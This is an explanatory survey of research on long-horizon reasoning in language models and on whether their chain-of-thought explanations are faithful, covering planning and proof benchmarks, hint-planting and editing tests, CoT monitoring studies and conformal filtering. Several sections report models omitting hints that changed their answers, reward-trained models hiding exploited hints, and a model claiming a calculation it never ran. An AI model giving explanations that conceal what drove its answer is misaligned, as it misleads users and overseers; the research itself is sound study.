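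Other critics had blamed sampling, the random choice of each token, because a long list of moves gives it many chances to produce a mistake. The researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 without sampling, so that it always picked the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers. Sampling was evidently not the main cause. This doesn't rule out compounding errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong, and a longer solution gives more chances for that.

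The researchers said that letting a model run a program would have defeated the purpose, which was to test whether it could carry out the steps itself. Lawsen's request for a program also fails to test this, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model can reproduce it without being able to follow it for 255 moves. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the failures to carrying out a plan, since the models began correctly and went wrong later.

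Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested two of the objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they removed output length as a factor by asking for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable river crossings, however, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Lawsen was therefore right about the river crossings, but output length does not explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

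### A million steps without an error

A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model, to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution in their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took 1,048,575 moves and contained no mistakes.

They split the task so that each call to the model produced only one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. A program copied that position into the next prompt. No call contained a long history, so earlier mistakes and digressions could not influence later moves.

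The team also had the model vote on each move. The program kept asking the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were wrong much more often. If the correct answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the probability that it gets k votes ahead first is

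$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The model was wrong about once in a thousand moves. At that rate, a run of a million moves without voting has practically no chance of success. Requiring each chosen move to lead by two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

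This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, in this case across repeated attempts at the same move. If the model got a particular position wrong most of the time, voting would select the wrong move. Before the full run, the team had the model attempt 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice each, and it got none of them wrong both times. But the full run included a few unusually difficult moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting.

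The result refutes the claim that a long enough process of unreliable steps must fail. But the team supplied the strategy and knew in advance how to divide the task into small steps, each with one correct answer. With voting, they succeeded where Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who split the task but did not use voting, had failed. A person who wants to know why a mission schedule leaves out an order can't supply a strategy like this, because finding the right chain of reasons is most of the work.

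### Planning against classical planners

Planning problems test whether a model can both find and follow a sequence of steps. Each problem specifies a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, and the model has to find actions that lead from the start to the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, based on an international planning competition. The largest block-stacking problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

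Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, the best of three classical planners, solved 234 when given 30 minutes per problem. Language models had improved quickly, from none solved by GPT-3.5 to 20 by GPT-4.1 and 205 by GPT-5.

The researchers also tested whether the models were relying on familiar words by replacing every name in the problems, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string of characters. This changes nothing for a classical planner, but it removes many of the clues a language model could use.

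| Kind of problem (45 each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving snacks) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
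| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's total fell by only 14 problems when the names were scrambled. GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, so those models depended much more on the wording. Gemini sometimes recognized a familiar kind of problem from its structure, such as Sokoban from its grid and boxes. It never did so for Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it lost only seven problems in total on those four. This is good evidence against the strong form of the first premise, that language models learn only statistical features. They still use such features, but the best model no longer needs familiar names to find long plans.

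The totals also combine results that varied widely by domain. Gemini was far ahead on Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, while the classical planner solved nearly twice as many Rovers problems. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for a plan that works. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners are still clearly better at it. A language model can also return a plan that breaks the rules, so its users still need a program to check its plans, as this study did.

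Gemini needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finished within seconds. Language models need clusters of specialized processors, and DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The researchers put the difference in energy and running time at several orders of magnitude.

### Proofs thousands of steps long

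*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on proofs that depend on every one of their parts. Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and an interpreter works backward from a question to the facts that would prove it. The paper's test, ProLong, contains 2,400 problems. Half the questions have a proof, and for the other half, one necessary fact was altered so that the proof fails.

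The problems are designed to make the logic as easy as possible. Only one rule can prove each conclusion, so there are no dead ends, and there are no loops or negations. Difficulty comes from the depth of the proof, which is the length of the longest chain of rules from the question down to a fact. Because each rule usually has two or more conditions, the proof grows much faster than its depth. At depth 20, a typical problem has 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts, and a complete proof must establish more than 4,000 separate statements. The interpreter solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

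All the models were nearly perfect on shallow proofs. Most scored close to chance beyond depth 10, where the problems are only about 2,500 tokens long. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 but falling to 67% at depth 20. Since always answering "unprovable" would score 50%, a model could get 67% by solving about a third of the problems and answering "unprovable" to the rest.

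Several models tended to answer "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer to 97 of the 100 questions that had a proof. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. When it missed a proof, it typically began reasoning correctly and then wrongly concluded that a necessary fact was missing.

The correct answers were often no better supported. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times at depth 22, but it named the altered fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others it named a nonexistent obstacle, in 15 its account was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasons. A user who looked only at the score would count all 84 as successes, though most lacked a valid explanation. These counts are somewhat uncertain because a language model sorted the responses and OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which might omit a fact that the full text contains. But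 DeepSeek, whose full reasoning is public, identified the altered fact in just 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. The counts don't show whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

Deeper problems are also longer, so the models might have had trouble finding facts in a long text. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked questions of different depths about the same programs, each around 2,600 tokens long. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 85.5% on questions that only required looking up a fact to 68.3% at depth 10. Length also affected accuracy, since the same models got 99.1% of the lookups right on very short programs.

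The output limit, which was 64,000 tokens for most models, may have lowered some of the scores. The researchers acknowledge that a higher limit might help on the deepest problems, and some of the smaller Qwen models did reach the limit. GPT-5.5 averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, so the limit was not usually what stopped it. But a full proof at depth 20 would take more than 40,000 tokens, at ten tokens per statement, so GPT-5.5 was probably skipping steps. The reasoning models in the Apple experiments also wrote less than they could have when the puzzles became large.

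The models answered these problems in text, without using an interpreter. A model that can run programs could pass a Prolog problem to an interpreter, and combined systems are designed to do this. The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Unique Games Conjecture are also far longer than anything in ProLong, and AI systems got them right with a checker that rejected invalid steps. The argument's conclusion therefore holds best for long, unchecked derivations that a model writes in one pass.

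The eight models in ProLong came out between February and April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. In one generation, OpenAI's models went from solving 20 of the planning problems to solving 205, so the best models probably now score higher than 67% at depth 20. Under the compounding formula, a model with a tenth of the errors per step could handle proofs with ten times as many steps. But the number of steps in ProLong roughly doubles with every two levels of depth, so that would add only six or seven levels.

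## Whether an explanation reports what produced the answer

In the ProLong test, GPT-5.5 often gave a wrong reason for a right answer. Those explanations were invalid, but they may still have been faithful reports of what produced the answer, because a model can reach a correct conclusion through a mistaken step. Anyone with the rules can check whether an explanation is valid by reading it, but checking whether it is faithful requires finding out how the model produced the answer.

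### Validity without faithfulness, and the reverse

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. The explanation is a valid argument, since 6 and 9 make 15, so the last digit is 5, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9, so the sum is 95. But the model had already reached 95 by a different method, which used two parallel paths. Anthropic's researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding "in its head".

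Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) report the opposite case in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They told a model that 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2% from a list of options. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The edited reasoning changed the answer, even though the resulting argument is invalid because 6% is not 4.67%.

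Which property matters depends on the reader. A student who wants to know what she still needs before she can take Algorithms needs valid reasons that are true, and it makes little difference to her how the model found them. Someone who suspects that a model refuses loans because of applicants' surnames needs a faithful explanation, because the model could justify every refusal with a valid argument based on income and debt.

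### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. An explanation has to identify all the important causes of the answer and describe correctly how they fit together, but it doesn't have to report every internal calculation. The right-hand column applies each requirement to the timetable.

| Requirement | Meaning | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each written step affects the answer | The model cites R2, but would refuse just the same if that step read "the department teaches Data Structures in semester 1" |
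| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the written reasoning | The model refuses because the question assumed a refusal, then writes an argument to match |
| Completeness | The explanation mentions every important cause | A professor's remark in the prompt swayed the model, and the explanation leaves it out |
| Soundness | The steps follow correct standards of reasoning | The model concludes from the credit cap alone that the course is closed |

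Here, "complete" and "sound" describe a single explanation and mean something different from what they mean for a solver. Barez and colleagues call the four requirements jointly necessary, but concede that soundness is not strictly needed because a model can reason incorrectly, as in the Huhulian argument. A test of faithfulness must therefore check for relevance, dependence and completeness.

Many researchers skip such tests. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain of thought being an accurate report of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 (40%) did.

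### Planting a hint

The contradictory yes-or-no answers described earlier suggest that something other than the written argument can settle a model's answer. Researchers can test for this directly by adding an influence of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
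3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the hint.

An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues influenced models more subtly in 2023 by rearranging the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions, where it could be wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the pattern never appeared in the explanations.

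Neither of those was a reasoning model. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists these as a user's or expert's opinion, an earlier answer, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, grading code, and information obtained without permission. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't take length as a sign that an explanation is faithful. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning, and these mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

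Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Models least often acknowledged following an earlier answer, doing so 35.5% of the time. The rate also depends partly on how responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so it would be rash to read the rise from 25% to 89.9% as progress.

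Users of a reasoning model also often don't read its chain of thought. They may see only the answer that follows, with a short justification. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both the chain of thought and the answer text for words connected with the hint.

| Chain of thought | Visible answer | Share of cases |
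|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits it | 55.4% |
| Omits it | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Omits it | Omits it | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most open chains of thought in the other study, mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a long chain of thought may contain by chance, so the true gap between chains of thought and answers is probably somewhat smaller. Even so, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

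Asking models to disclose hints can produce false reports and lower accuracy. In December 2025, Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models questions with misleading hints. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which had far fewer trials than the others. These rates are not comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but with the same instruction, they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 separate trials that had none. The instruction also cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points.

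Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed it when asked.

### Editing the chain of thought

A hint test can reveal an omitted cause, but it doesn't show whether the written steps affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this by altering the steps. They collected chains of thought, typically about four sentences long, from a model with 175 billion parameters. They then cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each sentence in turn, and made the model answer from what was left. In another version, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The table gives results for five of their eight sets of questions. The last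 two columns are averages over the points at which the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answer changed when cut short | Answer changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
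| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer with or without written reasoning, so most of that reasoning came after the answer was settled. On algebra, its answers depended heavily on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after writing a chain of thought than the 175-billion-parameter model did, presumably because the larger model could more often reach the correct answer without one.

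Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain of thought might help a model for reasons other than its content. The extra text might give the model more time to compute, so they replaced the chain with rows of dots, and accuracy didn't improve. The wording might carry a hidden code, so they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. For this model, at least, the benefit seems to have come from the content.

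Editing tests can also mislead. If someone deletes R2 and the model still refuses, R2 may still have been a real cause, because the lab clash alone is enough to close the course. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem inside language models, which often have several routes to one result. A model that has written "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144 still answers 12 when researchers delete that line. Conversely, a model's answer may change only because the edited chain is so unlike anything the model would write.

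### Changing what the explanation blames

Many explanations imply a prediction. If the reason for a refusal is that the department doesn't teach Data Structures in semester 1, and no other obstacle exists, the refusal should disappear once the department teaches the course that semester. One can therefore test an explanation by changing the condition it cites and asking again.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program and wrote that a function given the inputs 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9. The function returns values from 2 to 11. An investigating model proposed that the names of the inputs, "max" and "min", had misled Gemma. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't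 change what the function does.

A complete investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars. Unlike a hint test, it can examine causes that nobody planted. However, some edits change several things at once, and some behavior shifts for no apparent reason. For example, a trivial rewording can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues accept the results of individual experiments as facts, but not the explanations that the investigator builds from them. The experiments also show only which inputs matter, not what happens between input and answer.

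### Looking at the computation

Anthropic's researchers checked whether the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote matched its internal computation. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, they found an internal representation of the step it described, taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. In another version of that problem, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning ended at that answer instead.

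This is the most direct evidence available, but it is slow to gather and incomplete. In 2025 the researchers needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Their method captured only a fraction of that computation, so they may have missed a real calculation of the cosine.

Less demanding methods read a model's internal state without tracing each step. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal state whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written a word, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. For those hints, much of what determined the answer was already present when the reasoning began.

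A probe detects only the influence it was trained to find. Karvonen and colleagues tried three more general tools, which describe a model's internal state in words or as a list of concepts. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the text of a conversation and asked whether a change to the prompt would change the response. None of the tools' descriptions improved its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the suspected cause and the behavior, but those from one tool linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that did change the response.

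### When a model needs its written steps

A language model's layers limit how many steps it can do in a row before it has to write something down. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, survey research on this limit and report that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and logic, and little with questions that only require knowledge. When a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to do part of the computation in writing, where a reader can see it.

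METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this idea. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that a clue like "the answer is A" is so simple that a model doesn't need to write about it. Its researchers therefore wrote clues of varying difficulty, some of which hid the answer in a calculation or riddle. They added these clues to math problems that the models could not solve or guess, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. They also measured how well each model could decipher each clue without writing anything.

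In 21,272 runs where the model needed written steps to decipher the clue, the researchers found only three in which it plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. Given only the problem and the response, OpenAI's o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports the same pattern for 11 models from six families, but adds that whether a model needs written steps depends on the model as well as the task.

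METR's standard is looser than faithfulness in the sense used here. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7. METR accepts this because the calculation is visible, even though the model misstates where the numbers came from. When the researchers required models to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even for difficult clues. The researchers had also used an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on clues, and thought it might have made the models mention the clues more often. The experiment is strong evidence that a reader can detect a complicated influence from a chain of thought, but weaker evidence that the model will acknowledge that influence.

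Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a different objection to hint tests. They argue that the tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since any account in words leaves something out. In three small models, hint tests flagged at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. But when the researchers analyzed how the hints changed the answers, they found that part of the effect passed through the written reasoning even when it didn't mention the hint. For example, a hint that favors C may lead the model to write a more generous assessment of C and then choose it. In that case, the reasoning partly causes the answer.

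They also found that some models mention the hint if they get more attempts. If *c* out of *n* sampled explanations mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* explanations drawn from them does is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 16 attempts and a hint attributed to a professor, Gemma-3-4B mentioned the hint in at least one explanation close to 90% of the time, while the other two models did so less than 50% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time, but a user normally reads one explanation.

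In a later version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing a hint test doesn't show that the written reasoning played no part in producing the answer. But a person looking for the surname effect in loan decisions needs to know the omitted cause, and a long list of genuine minor causes would not help.

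### What a rule trace leaves out

Symbolic systems avoid most of these difficulties. The classic example is MYCIN, a program from the mid-1970s that identified blood infections and suggested treatments. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) reports that it had about 500 rules and took 20 person-years of work. Like a Prolog interpreter, it worked backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it, and it prompted the doctor for any that were missing. The doctor could ask "why" the program needed a fact and see the rule it was trying to apply, or ask "how" it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used. In an example from *Knowledge Technologies* (2008), a doctor wants to know why the program classified an organism as staphylococcus. The answer is that the organism stained gram-positive, was round, and grew in clumps.

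MYCIN's explanations were faithful by construction, because the program reached its conclusions only by applying rules and built its explanations from a record of those rules. The explanations were not always valid in the strict sense, since the rules had certainty factors, numbers that expressed how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. An organism could meet all three of a rule's conditions and still not be the one the rule identified.

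A symbolic explanation can lose this faithfulness if a separate program computes it. Suppose a solver refuses Algorithms after finding the conflict between R1 and R2, and the deletion algorithm then starts again from the full list of rules and returns R3 and R4. The student gets a valid and minimal explanation, but the solver refused because of a different conflict. This does little harm in the timetable, where both conflicts are real and anyone can look up the rules.

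William Clancey, who worked on explanation and teaching with MYCIN's rules in the early 1980s, raised the more serious objection that a trace shows which rules the program used but not the reason for having them. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), he argued that an expert system needs to keep three kinds of knowledge separate: facts about the subject, including what causes what; the strategy for working through a problem; and the justification for each inference. MYCIN's rules mixed these together or left them out. R1 also lacks a justification. A student who asks why Algorithms requires Data Structures can learn from the trace only that R1 requires it. The lecturer who proposed the rule may have had a good reason, such as that the first assignment uses binary trees, but nobody entered it.

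A successor called NEOMYCIN supplied part of what was missing. It kept a tree of diseases, from general to specific, separate from the rules for moving through it, so it could explain why it was pursuing one possibility before another. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), the aim was to explain the problem-solving strategies behind the medical rules. But such a program can report only the strategies and justifications that someone has written down, and writing them adds to the work of building the knowledge base. A language model can produce a plausible justification for R1 at once, though it may not be the one the lecturer had in mind.

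### Proofs attached afterwards

If a language model answers a question and a solver then proves the answer correct, the proof shows that the answer follows from the rules, but not how the model reached it. For example, if Claude answers 95 and a proof checker confirms that 36 + 59 = 95, the check gives no information about the two parallel paths that produced the answer.

The difference matters when the facts change. Suppose a model tells every student who asks "Why can't I take Algorithms?" that the course is closed, because the question assumes it is. This year, a solver can prove that answer from R1 and R2. Next year, the department teaches Data Structures in semester 1 and the lab moves, so the course is open to anyone who takes the prerequisite first, but the model still answers that it is closed. The solver will then fail to find a proof, which helps detect the error, but last year's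 valid proof gave no warning that the model was not using the rules.

The alternative is to let the proof produce the answer. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. Lanham and colleagues note that the program can't have been written to justify an answer already chosen, because the answer comes from running it. Young adds that the method doesn't extend to questions that nobody can put into symbols. The faithfulness also covers only how the program produces the answer, not why the model wrote that program. If a professor's remark in the prompt leads the model to write a rule that closes Algorithms, the interpreter will apply the rule, and the trace will show the rule but not the remark that led to it.

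## Statistical guarantees for language-model reasoning

If nobody has formalized a subject, the strongest guarantee available is a statistical limit on how often answers contain errors. Conformal prediction provides this limit by using graded past answers to decide how much of each new answer to keep.

### Choosing a cut-off from graded answers

Suppose a university has a chatbot that answers questions about degrees. A program splits 100 past answers into separate claims, and staff grade each claim as right or wrong. The program also gives each claim a confidence score, usually by having the model answer the question several more times and counting how often the claim reappears. Like the voting on Tower of Hanoi moves, this method uses repetition as a sign of correctness.

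The program will delete every claim whose confidence is at or below a cut-off. It scores each graded answer by the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its errors, which is the highest confidence among its wrong claims. An answer without errors scores zero. If an answer has a right claim at 0.9, a wrong one at 0.6 and another right one at 0.4, its score is 0.6. A cut-off of 0.6 would delete the wrong claim, but also the right claim at 0.4.

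To allow errors in 10% of filtered answers, the program sorts the 100 scores from smallest to largest and uses the 91st as the cut-off. For n graded answers and an error allowance α, the position in the list is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 101 \times 0.9 \rceil = 91$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This version of the method is split conformal prediction, because it keeps the graded answers separate from the new ones.

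The guarantee assumes that the graded answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new answer's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking of all the scores. If it is among the lowest 91, the cut-off removes all the errors. The chance of that is 91/101, or about 90.1%. In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{no errors remain}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

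so with 100 graded answers the chance lies between 90% and about 91%. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal, which a little random noise can ensure. The lower limit holds however poor the confidence scores are. Bad scores only make the program delete more true claims.

An error allowance of 1% requires at least 99 graded answers, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, and the program has to delete every claim. Exceeding these minimums isn't always enough in practice. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, had 202 solutions to math problems, but so few contained errors that their method deleted every claim at allowances of 1% and 2%.

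### Keeping an argument together

Deleting claims one at a time works for a biography, where a person's date of birth doesn't depend on her job, but it can make an argument invalid. Suppose the chatbot writes that Algorithms requires Data Structures in semester 1, that the department doesn't teach Data Structures then, and that Algorithms is therefore closed. If the claim about the department has low confidence, the program deletes it and keeps the other two. Both are true, but the first is no longer enough to prove the second.

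*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in filtered GPT-4 solutions. In one exercise, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a line, and the goal is to find p + q. GPT-4 calculated the slope as −3/2, calculated it again as −9/(p − 2), set the two equal and correctly found p = 8. It then made a mistake solving for q. Filtering the claims one at a time removed the mistake but also the second slope calculation, so the next step used −9/(p − 2) without deriving it.

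The researchers therefore set a stricter standard, coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₙ meets it if

$$\text{for every } i,\; y_i \text{ is deducible from } y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\; X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}$$

where X is the question and C_true is the ground truth, the body of knowledge that graders accept without argument. The ground truth depends on the question, since a proof that √2 is irrational can't assume that it is. Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. The standard is close to that of a valid explanation with true reasons, except that human judgment replaces entailment. It doesn't require relevance, so a well-supported argument about something else would also pass.

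To keep claims with their support, the method uses a deducibility graph, which has an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through others. An ideal graph would trace every correct claim back to the ground truth, and a program could keep only those claims. The researchers had GPT-4o draw approximate graphs, which show what each claim relies on but not which claims are wrong. An approximate graph must meet two conditions for any set of claims that includes all their ancestors. If the set is coherently factual in some order, it must be coherently factual in every order that follows the arrows. If it is not coherently factual in any order, adding more claims must never make it so.

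The procedure has five steps:

1. Split GPT-4's solution into claims and have GPT-4o draw the graph.
2. Give each claim a risk score according to how rarely it appears in five alternative solutions. In one version, the final score is the average of the claim's own risk and the median risk of the claims that rely on it.
3. Raise a risk limit in stages. At each stage, keep the claims within the limit, then delete any claim that has lost an ancestor. This produces a series of partial arguments, each at least as long as the one before.
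4. For each graded solution, record the limit at which a partial argument first fails the standard.
5. Calculate a cut-off from these limits, and return the longest partial argument of the new solution that stays below it.

On the line problem, this method kept both calculations of the slope. It dropped one true claim, but the remaining steps made sense without it. A filter can delete a wrong answer but can't replace it, so the reader still didn't get the right value of p + q.

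### How much of the argument survives

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the method on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The share of coherently factual outputs stayed within the theorem's limits. With a target of 90%, the method kept "80% or more" of the claims according to the paper's abstract, and "close to 80%" according to its results section. With a target of 85%, it kept nearly 90%. Filtering claims one at a time produced too few coherently factual outputs to meet the targets.

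The method also came close to its targets on FELM, a set of word problems that test reasoning, and its slight misses may come from errors in the graphs. Filtering claims one at a time missed every target on FELM. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical, and some of their arrows formed loops.

At the 90% level, only 64% of the error-free MATH outputs contained a correct final answer. The rest contained correct steps but no final answer. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the filtered steps and asked it to complete the solution, its error rate fell from 28% to 10.9%, compared with 16.6% when they filtered claims individually. The guarantee doesn't cover the steps that GPT-4 added.

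Later studies kept very different shares of the claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues repeated the procedure on solutions by GPT-5-mini and also trained a scorer that uses both a claim's place in the graph and how often the model repeats it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, applied the cut-off during generation, so that the model stopped once the argument became too risky.

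Mo, Tan and Zhang (July 2026) extended the approach to scientific text in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*. Their program checks each new step against physical laws, such as conservation of energy, and against the steps before it. If a step fails, the model tries again from the steps that passed.

| Study | Problems | Method | Claims kept at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | MATH | Graph, scores from repetition | About 80% |
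| Hittesdorf and colleagues | MATH | Graph, scores from repetition | 46% |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues | MATH | Graph, trained scorer | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | MATH | Stops during writing | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | GSM8K (school math) | Stops during writing | 27% |
| Mo and colleagues | PhyX (physics) | Checks and retries each step | 80% |

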